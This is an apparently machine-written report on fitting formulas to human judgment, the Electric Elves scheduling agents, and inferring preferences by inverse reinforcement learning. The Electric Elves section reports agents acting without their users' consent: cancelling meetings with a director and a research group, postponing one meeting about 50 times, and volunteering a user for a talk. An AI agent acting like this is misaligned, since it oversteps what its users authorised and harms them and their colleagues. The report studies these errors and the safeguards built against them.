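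Later studies of experts mostly agree with Goldberg's. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks, from forecasting hail to predicting bankruptcies. In this field, "bootstrapping" means replacing people with formulas fitted to their judgments. The formulas did better than the people in 42 tasks, and their average lead was 0.07. The lead was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, but these estimates were too uncertain to show that expertise affected the lead.

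Whether a formula outperforms the person it was fitted to can depend on how its inputs are scaled. In one disputed study, Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and the formulas fitted to their judgments 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own formula. But a few firms had extreme ratios, which can distort a weighted sum. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the formulas to the same judgments, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers.

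### Weights drawn at random

Robyn Dawes, another Oregon psychologist, at first agreed with Goldberg that these formulas succeeded because they extracted the sound principles that experts follow but apply unevenly. Dawes (1972) retracted this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing, "I was wrong." He had compared the formulas only with the experts, and never with formulas whose weights were set independently of the experts.

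To make that comparison, he asked a research assistant to draw the weights at random. The assistant first put all the scores on a common scale and turned them so that a higher score always pointed towards the outcome. The weights were then random positive numbers. For each task, the assistant built 10,000 such formulas. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports the average correlations with the true outcomes in five tasks:

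| What people judged | People | Formulas fitted to the people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's task) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
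| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

In Goldberg's task, the psychologists' own weights did only 0.01 better than random ones, and in the three tasks about graduate students they did worse than random. Equal weights did better than the fitted formulas every time. In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) compared random weights with expert judgments about hiring. In three datasets with a total sample of 847, random weights did reliably better than the experts, as long as the same weights were applied to every candidate.

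So most of the benefit comes from adding up relevant scores in the same way every time. Somebody still has to know which scores are relevant and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes thought experts are good at this, but they are bad at combining the scores in their heads. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each sample, and rated how severe the disease was. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

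Weights matter so little in these tasks because different weighted sums tend to rank cases alike. For example, if two scores X and Y are unrelated, the results of the formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as test results and grades might, the correlation between the formulas' results rises to 0.93.

Flights are different, because cheap ones are often slow. Dawes says that the choice of weights seems to matter little as long as the scores are not negatively correlated. If X is cheapness, Y is speed and their correlation is −0.5, the results of the two formulas have a correlation of only 0.50. An agent with the wrong weights may therefore sort patients well but choose flights badly. Equal weights are a reasonable default when the scores are positively correlated, but for flights it is better to find out how much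 the traveller would pay to save an hour.

### What a good fit reveals about the person

A formula that predicts people's judgments may be a poor description of how they reach them. Dawes called weighted sums "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit too easily. They closely approximate almost any rule in which raising a given score always moves the judgment in the same direction, whatever the other scores are. Errors in measuring the scores make such rules look even more like weighted sums.

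Paul Hoffman had made a related point more than ten years earlier in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). He argued that two different formulas can predict someone's judgments equally well, so even perfect prediction would not show which one the person was using. In his simplest example, a person's judgments match both X + Y and the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. For positive scores the two formulas give the same number, but the steps for computing it are quite different.

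Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. He thought that a formula fitted to someone's judgments, like a chemical formula, is accurate and useful for predicting some things but does not describe the underlying structure.

Hoffman also described a counselling psychologist, "D", who rated how sociable people were from eight personality scores. D said he paid little attention to scores near the average and considered some scores in pairs, which counted only if both were extreme. Hoffman built these features into a formula whose results had a correlation of 0.88 with D's ratings. A plain weighted sum reached 0.91.

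Hoffman wondered whether people like to think they are more complex than they are, but admitted that one case could not establish this. By his own argument, the better fit of the weighted sum does not show that D was adding up scores. D may have followed the rule he described, and a weighted sum would still have come close to it. Hoffman may also have translated D's words into mathematics imperfectly.

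An agent would need to know which account is right only in unusual cases where the two formulas disagree, such as the sale fare and the traveller's ten-hour limit.

### Bail decisions in Houston

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, fitted models to 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, a magistrate decided after a hearing whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or require cash bail. The researchers used small decision trees rather than weighted sums. In these trees, a short series of yes-or-no questions about such things as age and earlier warrants leads to a decision.

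They also dealt directly with Hoffman's problem by collecting, for each magistrate, all the simple trees that fit about equally well, rather than picking one best tree. One magistrate had 1,188 of these and another had 27. Anyone looking at a single tree could easily have mistaken it for the magistrate's own rule.

Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions disagreed with every good tree. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree no more than five questions deep matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. But excluding the hardest cases raises that figure, and because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, a rule of always refusing would also have matched most decisions.

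The decisions that no tree could explain are more informative. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them and traced every decision in the sample to an error in the data, to charges outside the county that the data did not include, or to a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned. A formula fitted to these magistrates' decisions would have treated such decisions as noise, though in many of them the magistrate knew something that the formula lacked. Goldberg's psychologists could not have had that advantage, because they saw only the 11 scores that their formulas used.

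Manchanda and colleagues did not measure what happened after release, so their study does not show whether the trees would have made better decisions. A review, *Man and machine* (2026), describes some evidence from a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York. In that study, a model trained only to predict what judges would do did better than the judges at reducing crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court.

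### When the person's own wishes are the standard

In all these comparisons, something other than the expert's opinion determines who was right. Even at the suicide prevention centre, there is a right answer about each caller, though the psychologist may never learn it. Goldberg could therefore show that most of what the formulas left out of the experts' judgments did not make those judgments more accurate.

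An agent that books flights has no such check. Suppose it fits a formula to a traveller's past bookings, and one booking doesn't match: a long layover in Tokyo when a faster flight cost the same. The traveller may have misread the times or wanted to see a friend. The agent treats the booking as noise in either case, and only the traveller can say which it was.

If the traveller's own choices become the standard in the lens model equation, the person and the standard are the same, so G and C are both 1 and Rₑ equals Rₛ. The person's accuracy is then Rₛ² + (1 − Rₛ²), which is exactly 1, and the formula's accuracy is Rₛ. With the psychologists' average Rₛ of 0.77, a formula that was more accurate than the person at diagnosis would now be much less accurate, even though both sets of ratings are unchanged. A formula scored on agreement with a person can therefore never score higher than that person,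 even if its choices lead to better outcomes.

Asking people the same question twice reveals some of the noise in their judgments. Hoffman had people judge the same profiles again several days later, and for two of the people, the correlations between the first and second judgments were 0.88 and 0.84. The profiles were identical, so no fixed rule could have produced the changes. If two diagnoses of the same case conflict, at least one must be inaccurate. But a traveller who picks the early flight on Monday and the late one on Friday may have wanted different things on those days.

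Pooling many people's judgments also works less well when the judgments express preferences. The 29 psychologists were all trying to identify the same diagnosis, so averaging their judgments brought them closer to it. If one traveller loves stopovers and another hates them, the average describes neither. Averaging the Houston magistrates' rules would hide similar differences, since similar cases got the same outcome 76% of the time when one magistrate decided them and only about 55% when different magistrates did.

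Some choices are mistakes whatever a person's priorities are. In 1974, police in Denver wanted to replace their standard bullet, and Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate the alternatives for stopping power and for the harm they would do to the person shot and to bystanders. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one on every count, so no set of weights could have favoured the old bullet. But Dawes notes that eight bullets were left after removing any that another bullet beat on every count, and choosing among the eight did depend on how much each quality mattered. Ballistics tests could not show how much each should matter, and the policymakers could not agree, so the researchers gave every quality equal weight, and the city council accepted the result.

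## Electric Elves: office assistants that learned when to decide for their users

Nobody acted on the ratings that Goldberg's formulas gave to old cases, but in June 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California began letting software act on its predictions about the group's own members. The system, Electric Elves, gave each of about ten people an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, volunteered the user for research talks and ordered lunch. The system tracked people through their calendars, computer activity and GPS receivers attached to handheld computers. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes how the group's leader, Milind Tambe, got stuck in traffic after going to the airport to collect a visitor. The GPS readings showed that he would miss a meeting, and his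 Friday postponed it without any action from him.

Friday often had too little information to make such decisions well, but asking about every one would have been a nuisance. The group turned to adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies which decisions it makes itself and which it hands to a person. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the group got this wrong at first and what they built instead.

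### Two decision trees

The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers. When a user looked likely to miss the start of a meeting, Friday showed a dialog box with remedies, such as postponing the meeting by five minutes or cancelling it. The user could also indicate in a check-box whether Friday should consult them in similar situations. Each reply gave Friday an example of what the user wanted done and whether they wanted to be consulted.

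A standard program called C4.5 turned these examples into two decision trees, which are series of questions like the ones fitted to the Houston magistrates. An action tree used eleven facts, such as the meeting's time and the number of attendees, to predict which remedy the user would choose. A permission tree used twelve facts to predict whether the user would want to be asked. If the user was predicted to want this, Friday asked; otherwise it carried out the remedy the action tree had predicted.

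Friday handed a decision to its user only when the facts resembled those of earlier cases in which the user had wanted a say. It did not calculate its confidence or how much harm a mistake would do. The users had ticked a box about "situations like this", and the permission tree determined which situations those were.

*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) reports a two-week trial with five people. Friday stopped making errors for one user after about ten meetings, and that user let it decide everything. Another user tended to pick a different remedy each time, so Friday kept guessing wrong, and this user let it decide nothing. Both reactions were reasonable, but ten or twenty ordinary meetings are weak evidence of how Friday will handle an unusual one.

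### Four mistakes

When users did not answer, Friday would wait indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether to begin. The group then had Friday follow the action tree after five minutes without a reply. This helped, but once the agents were running around the clock, they made some mistakes that Scerri and colleagues call dramatic.

Tambe's Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. It had over-generalised from its training examples, a common fault in rules learned from few cases. Its decision tree also could not represent that cancelling on a director is much worse than postponing a chat with a colleague.

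Friday, David Pynadath's software assistant, wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Pynadath hadn't answered its question within five minutes, so the time limit forced it to decide without him.

Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else, and a user who has agreed to a five-minute delay once or twice has not said whether a fiftieth is acceptable. An evaluator who scored each decision separately might have found nothing wrong.

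Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give. Both faults contributed, because Friday had over-generalised from a few examples and then acted on the result when the time limit expired.

Scerri and colleagues think the trees might eventually have learned to avoid all this, but only with a very large amount of data. Friday got its data by asking users questions, so collecting that much would have meant interrupting them many times.

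### Strategies for a user who may not reply

Most earlier research on adjustable autonomy had assumed that people answer promptly, so the agent chose just once between asking and acting. Scerri and colleagues replaced that choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps the agent plans in advance. In their notation, H means handing the decision to the human, A means that the agent decides, and D means changing the arrangements with other people to gain time, for example by postponing the meeting. The five-minute limit is equivalent to the strategy H(5)A, in which the agent asks, waits up to five minutes, and then decides alone. Under HDA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides alone only if the user still has not replied.

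To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. For a strategy that asks the user and takes the decision back after a time T, this is

expected utility = ∫₀ᵀ p(t)·[Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T)·[Q_A − W(T)]

Q_H is the value of the user's decision, and Q_A is the value of the agent's. W(t) is the harm to the group of having no decision until time t. p(t) is the likelihood of a reply at each moment, and S(T) is the chance that none has come by time T. The integral covers the cases where the user replies in time, and the last term covers those where the agent has to decide. Postponing the meeting adds a fixed penalty but makes further waiting less harmful, because the meeting is further off.

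Suppose Friday asks its user at 2:55 about a meeting at 3:00. The user's answer would be worth 50 points to the group, and Friday's best guess would be worth 30. The user has a one in two chance of replying in any five minutes, so waiting five more minutes brings an expected gain of ½ × (50 − 30) = 10 points. The harm from waiting grows as people gather in the room.

| Time | Expected gain from waiting five more minutes | Cost of waiting five more minutes | Better choice |
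|---|---|---|---|
| 2:55 | 10 | 1 | Wait |
| 3:00 | 10 | 4 | Wait |
| 3:05 | 10 | 16 | Stop waiting |

Friday should therefore wait until 3:05 and then stop, although the user is as likely to reply in the next five minutes as before. At 2:55 this plan is worth 42 points on average, compared with 30 for guessing immediately.

Guessing is not the only way to stop waiting. At 3:05 Friday could postpone the meeting to 3:15, which is again ten minutes away. Say that this annoys people enough to cost 10 points, and that waiting is free until five minutes before the new start, after which it costs 1 point and then 4 as before. The value of the plan can then be worked out backwards:

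- At 3:20, with still no reply, Friday guesses, which is worth 30.
- At 3:15, waiting is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 30 − 4 = 36.
- At 3:10, it is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 36 − 1 = 42.
- At 3:05, it is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 42 = 46.

After subtracting the 10 points for the postponement, 36 remain, which is still better than guessing at 3:05.

The best strategy depends on where the user is. Users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on their workstation, but an hour to answer a message on a handheld computer. When the average is an hour, the chance of a reply within five minutes is only about 8%, so the expected gain from waiting is 1.6 points. Friday should then stop waiting at 3:00, and should not postpone, because a postponement would add less than 4 points and subtract 10. In the model Scerri and colleagues used, postponing helps most when the chance of a quick reply is neither very high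 nor very low.

Whether to keep waiting also depends on how bad the agent's guess might be. If a wrong cancellation could do so much harm that Friday's guess is worth −50 on average, waiting five more minutes has an expected gain of 50 points, so it is worthwhile even at 3:05. A fixed five-minute limit works well when the agent decides about as well as the user, but very badly when the user decides much better.

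These calculations assume that a user who has been silent for ten minutes is as likely to answer in the next five as one who has just received the question. If the penalty for waiting also rose by a steady 4 points every five minutes, the agent should never take the decision back from a silent user. Scerri and colleagues found the assumption about replies a reasonable approximation for people who move around an office. It would be a poor one if the user might have switched off their phone, because that becomes more likely with each minute of silence.

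### From a strategy to a policy

In practice, users moved about, and the harm done by waiting depended on the meeting. The group handled this with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of decisions with uncertain results. It lists the states, meaning all the situations that the agent distinguishes, and the actions available in each. For every action, it gives the probabilities of the possible next states, which depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. It also includes rewards and penalties.

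A computer then finds the best policy, a table that gives one action for every state. It calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, much as the example worked back from 3:20, and repeats this until the values stop changing.

Friday's process had about 2,800 states for each meeting, each combining details such as the time, the user's location and any reply. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of a policy. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. At the starting time it waits, and five minutes later it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes. If the user moves in the meantime, the state changes and Friday looks up the action for the new state.

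The penalties covered colleagues' time, changes to the schedule and interruptions to the user, with a higher penalty for a phone message than for a dialog box. To prevent another run of 50 delays, the designers also made the penalty for a fourth postponement infinite, which ruled it out regardless of the other penalties.

The new version learned much less from its user than the old one. The designers set the penalties, and the agents learned only some of the probabilities, such as how likely a user was to arrive on time. The agents also used a simple model of the user, in which every answer was correct and someone who asked for a 15-minute delay would be there when it ended.

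Scerri and colleagues tested how much a wrong penalty would matter by varying the penalties one at a time and counting the states in which the policy called for each action. Small changes to the values in use made little difference. Over a wider range, the number of states in which Friday asked its user rose and then fell as the penalty for postponing increased. Friday needed the user most in the middle of the range, because it could safely postpone a meeting by itself when the penalty was low and safely rule out postponing when it was high. The policy was less stable when they changed the value of holding the meeting without the user, although the value they had chosen lay in a stable range. These tests show that the designers did not have to get the numbers exactly right, but not that the numbers matched what users cared about.

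### Seven months in the office

The group used Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000. Chalupsky and colleagues report that the agents monitored 1,128 meetings and that 285 were rescheduled, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. Scerri and colleagues give a lower total for the same seven months, nearly 700 meetings. They say that about half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and that the agents made at least half of the delays for most users. In both accounts, the agents did much of the rescheduling, but people still stepped in often.

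After the new design replaced the decision trees, none of the four mistakes happened again. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Members almost stopped emailing each other about being late. The agents also ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, and each Friday could bid on its user's behalf. One winner's bid had described him as willing but not capable. The agents picked the speaker without human help in six of eight cases.

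The auctions did not need a Markov decision process. The meetings they were held for were much alike and bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern, so one strategy suited them all, and the researchers replaced the process with three lines of code. Tested on the records of three auctions, the new code closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% of the time remaining, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the original. The Markov decision process was useful only where circumstances varied, as they did in decisions about the meetings themselves.

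The users had built the system themselves, which may have made them unusually forgiving. Scerri and colleagues call Friday's decisions reasonable but not always optimal, and say that users' feedback was too subjective to settle the question. The new design also changed several things at once, including the weighing of costs, the planning ahead and the limit on postponements, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) report in *Beyond the elves* that a related system for monitoring travel ran into problems when they deployed it outside their own office, at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

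The agents also changed how people behaved. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. An agent that learned from those arrival times would have treated a habit it had caused as a preference. Users also felt they had less privacy, since the agents tracked their location and posted it on a web page.

### Rules that users added

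Even with the improved planning, users wanted to fix some decisions in advance. They often knew things the designers didn't, such as that they would always answer if they were in their office when a meeting began. Few people could express this as a probability or a numerical penalty, and an agent might have needed a great many interactions to learn it. The researchers therefore built a tool for entering constraints, which this report calls standing rules. A constraint could forbid or require a state or an action. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required them to ask before acting in certain situations.

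A high penalty would not have had the same effect, because a larger benefit can always outweigh it. If moving a meeting to noon carries a 20-point penalty but saves the group 30 points of waiting, the agent will move it. With constraints, the program compares policies first on whether they break a prohibition, then on which requirements they meet, and only then on expected utility, so no predicted benefit can outweigh a constraint.

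The program also forbids any state in which a user's rules leave no permitted action, and any earlier action that might lead to such a state. Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the resulting policy will never break a prohibition, provided it starts from a state that isn't forbidden. A matching proof covers requirements. The calculation also reveals when a user's rules conflict, so the agent can tell the user instead of silently dropping one of them.

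The proof is about the model, so it holds in the office only if the model includes every possible outcome of each action and Friday identifies the current state correctly. A rule such as "ask me if I'm in my office" gives no protection when the sensors wrongly place the user somewhere else. Such a rule also doesn't help in situations the user never thought of.

Each user was able or willing to write only a few constraints. The researchers pooled everyone's constraints and found ten different ones. Together these ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 states and reduced the average number of actions available in each remaining state from about 3.3 to 2.5. That still left most of the decisions to the agent's planning.

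## Inferring what people want from a mistaken model of how they choose

The designers of Electric Elves chose the penalties for late and postponed meetings themselves. An agent might instead infer such numbers from its user's behaviour, and the standard method for this is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each action or outcome, and searches for behaviour with a high total score. The inverse problem, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, is to start from someone's behaviour and find the reward function that explains it.

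Inferring what people want is harder than copying their behaviour, but a copy is little use when the situation changes. If an airline drops the flight a traveller always took, an agent that knows how the traveller values time and money can still choose a replacement. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same advantage in self-driving vehicles, which can use reward functions inferred from expert demonstrations to drive in unfamiliar surroundings.

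To infer a reward function from a person's behaviour, an agent needs a model of how that person chooses. No such model is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward function.

### The Boltzmann model

The usual human model assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. It takes its name from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same shape for the energies of particles. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(β·R(a)), so that

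P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(b))

where R(a) is the reward from a and the sum runs over all the options b. The number β measures how consistently the person chooses. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they pick the best option more and more reliably.

With two options, the formula becomes

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β·(R(A) − R(B))

Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, β times the difference in reward is about 1. The choices determine only this product, so the agent has to assume a value for β before it can work out how much better A is.

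| Assumed β | Inferred advantage of A over B | Is A worth an extra price of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the true value) | 2 | Yes, with a gain of 1 |
| 1 | 1 | It breaks even |
| 2 | 0.5 | No, with a loss of 0.5 |

An agent that assumes β = 2 overestimates how consistent the person is. It therefore infers from their wavering that A and B are almost equally good, and wrongly declines to pay 1 for A.

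This mistake depends on the price being in units that the agent did not learn from the person. Suppose the agent also sees the person choose between A at a price of 1 and B for nothing. The true advantage of A is then 1, so the person picks A about 62% of the time. The agent infers an advantage of 0.25, which is still positive, so it pays for A. Its estimates are all a quarter of the right size, but in the right order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong level of randomness "simply amounts to a rescaled reward". An agent can therefore tolerate a wrong β if it learns about prices from the same choices as everything else, and if the person is equally consistent throughout. A person who chooses more carefully on fares than on seats would still mislead it.

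### People who do not look far ahead

Random slips tend to cancel out over many choices, but people also make the same mistake again and again. A traveller might always book the cheapest fare and so spread their flights over five airlines. Keeping to one airline would earn them a free flight home at the end of the year, which they would love, but they never think that far ahead. An agent that assumes they plan ahead will conclude that they don't care about the free flight, and it will become more confident of this as they make more bookings.

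Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give a similar example on a small grid with one reward nearby and another farther away. A person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the near reward because the far one is more than four steps away. An agent using the Boltzmann model infers that the near reward is worth almost as much as the far one, or more.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with several such habits, including excessive optimism and a belief that they control random events. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the agent's answer. When the agent treated a systematically biased person as a Boltzmann chooser, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guesses.

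Their other results are more encouraging. In many cases, an agent that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one using the Boltzmann model, even when it had the wrong formula for short-sightedness. Bias can also make behaviour more informative. In a simulated motorway merge, drivers who planned seven steps ahead drove much the same way however much they valued speed, so an agent learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. An agent that knew these drivers were short-sighted got about half the information it needed to identify which of four reward functions they had.

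According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have tried both to build known biases into the human model by hand and to learn the model from data. Some biases, however, raise the question of which wishes the agent should serve. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, which means that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Before buying, they value the whole plan at

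−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so they buy. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

Most methods instead assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ usually a little below 1. Someone who discounts this way never changes their mind merely because time has passed. An agent that assumes this and repeatedly sees the person buy gym memberships and go home may conclude that they enjoy buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that for people who do not discount exponentially, behaviour alone generally cannot identify the best policy, even if the agent has unlimited data and knows how they discount. The person's own view of which policy is best also changes between buying the membership and arriving at the gym door.

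### Separating wishes from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an agent cannot avoid these mistakes by assuming nothing about how people choose and learning both their wishes and their errors from behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including their biases. The agent observes only π, and many pairs of p and R produce the same π.

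Suppose a traveller keeps buying cheap tickets with terrible layovers. All of these accounts fit:

| What the traveller wants | How the traveller chooses | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and quick flights | Compares fares but overlooks layovers | (p, R) |
| Exactly the tickets they buy | Always picks what they want most | (p_g, R_π) |
| Anything except the tickets they buy | Always picks what they want least | (−p_g, −R_π) |
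| Nothing | Follows the same habits whatever they want | (p_π, 0) |

R_π is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, p_g is a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, and p_π is a planner that produces π whatever the reward. The accounts also predict the same future bookings, so watching for longer does not help tell them apart. But the sensible account in the top row supports buying a flight with a short layover, while the one below it supports another 27 hours in an airport.

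Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each account. The programs for the three strange accounts need only the behaviour itself and a few extra lines. A sensible account must also include the details of the person's biases, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the strange accounts. It also does not distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the wishes and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann proved these points about the strange and reversed accounts for any reasonable programming language. Their claim that the sensible account is longer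 is a conjecture supported by examples.

An agent that really assumed nothing would risk a great deal. Let regret be the value a person loses because the agent does not follow the best policy for their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that, for any policy π the agent follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · (the largest regret that any policy could have under any R)

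Since every R fits the behaviour under some planner, the agent cannot rule out at least half of the worst possible loss.

People still judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, for example that the traveller doesn't want to end up on an airport bench. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake, and that they cannot have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that a minimal set of them would let an agent learn the rest from data. An agent that asks the traveller also needs such an assumption, because the answer is another piece of behaviour, and the agent must assume that people usually mean what they say.

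### What modest assumptions recover

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied how much an agent can learn from people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different film genres. They began with the weak assumption that the person has "no regret", meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. Under this assumption, an agent that treats the person's latest choice as the best option does nearly as well as the person. Its total loss over T choices is at most 1 + f(T), where f(T) is an upper limit on the person's own total loss.

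But no method can recover the rest of the reward function from this assumption alone. If the traveller's favourite flight sells out, the agent may not know which flight comes second. The researchers then assumed that the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern with a known β. Under this stronger assumption, the agent could recover the relative values of all the options from how often the person chose each one, and so identify the traveller's second choice. If the assumption is false, the agent may choose the wrong flight.

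Watching people in different environments can also rule out some accounts of what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, a learned reward function can work in new ones even when the data do not fully identify it. Adding environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, though, because the strange accounts fit people's behaviour in all of them.

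Collecting more data does not correct a wrong model of how a person chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes statistical errors from such behavioural misspecification. An agent with a misspecified model can still infer a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether improving a human model reliably improves the inferred reward in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They represent the reward function as a set of numbers θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The person's true numbers are θ*, and the agent picks the estimate θ̃ that makes the observed actions most probable under its human model. The person's real policy is π* and the assumed one is π̃. They measure the gap between the policies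 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π* − log π̃ over the actions the person takes and is zero when the policies match.

They first proved a discouraging result for actions on a continuous scale, such as the setting of a dimmer switch. For any data set and any human model, there is a person whose policy differs from the model by less than any chosen amount, in every situation, and yet

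‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ · (the largest possible squared distance between two values of θ)

A person who likes dim light might be oddly drawn to one exact bright setting. This quirk affects such a narrow range that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the agent's model of how they choose. But if the agent only sees the person choose that setting, it will infer that they love bright light. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that the agent happens to see.

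Their encouraging result needs two conditions. Only one value of θ may best explain the data under the person's real policy, and both policies must be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that for some c > 0 and every situation s, action a and pair of values θ and θ′,

log π(a|s; θ′) ≤ log π(a|s; θ) + ∇log π(a|s; θ)·(θ′ − θ) − (c/2)·‖θ′ − θ‖²

In words, if you plot the log-probability of an action against θ, the curve always bends downwards at least as sharply as a parabola whose steepness depends on c. It can't have a flat stretch or two peaks. Under these conditions,

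average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·D

where D is the divergence between the policies at θ*, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

With plenty of data, the agent's estimate θ̃ fits the behaviour at least as well as θ* does under the assumed model. No policy fits the behaviour better on average than the person's real one, whose fit exceeds that of the assumed model at θ* by exactly D. So θ̃ can fit better than θ* by at most D. Strong log-concavity means that any value at a distance d from the best-fitting value, θ̃, fits worse by at least (c/2)·d². Taking d as the distance from θ̃ to θ* gives (c/2)·d² ≤ D, which is the bound. If D is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is no more than about 0.2.

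Log-concavity can fail in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small navigation task in which going up is best when the reward at stake, θ, is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up is then evidence for two separate ranges of θ.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most proportional to the error in γ, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, a true γ of 0.97 and an assumed γ of 0.98, their formula shows only that D is below 500.

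Their experiments are more reassuring than that number. In simulated grid worlds and a game of landing a spacecraft, the agent inferred the reward more accurately when its model of the human was more accurate. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the researchers moved the agent's human model from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation of these players, the agent's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. In each experiment, though, the agent had to infer only a single number.

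### When a small error becomes a large one

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, partly because they measured error differently. Their distance d between two reward functions depends on how the functions rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The two measures can disagree completely, as in this choice between two options:

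| True advantage of A over B | Inferred advantage | Squared error | Ranking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
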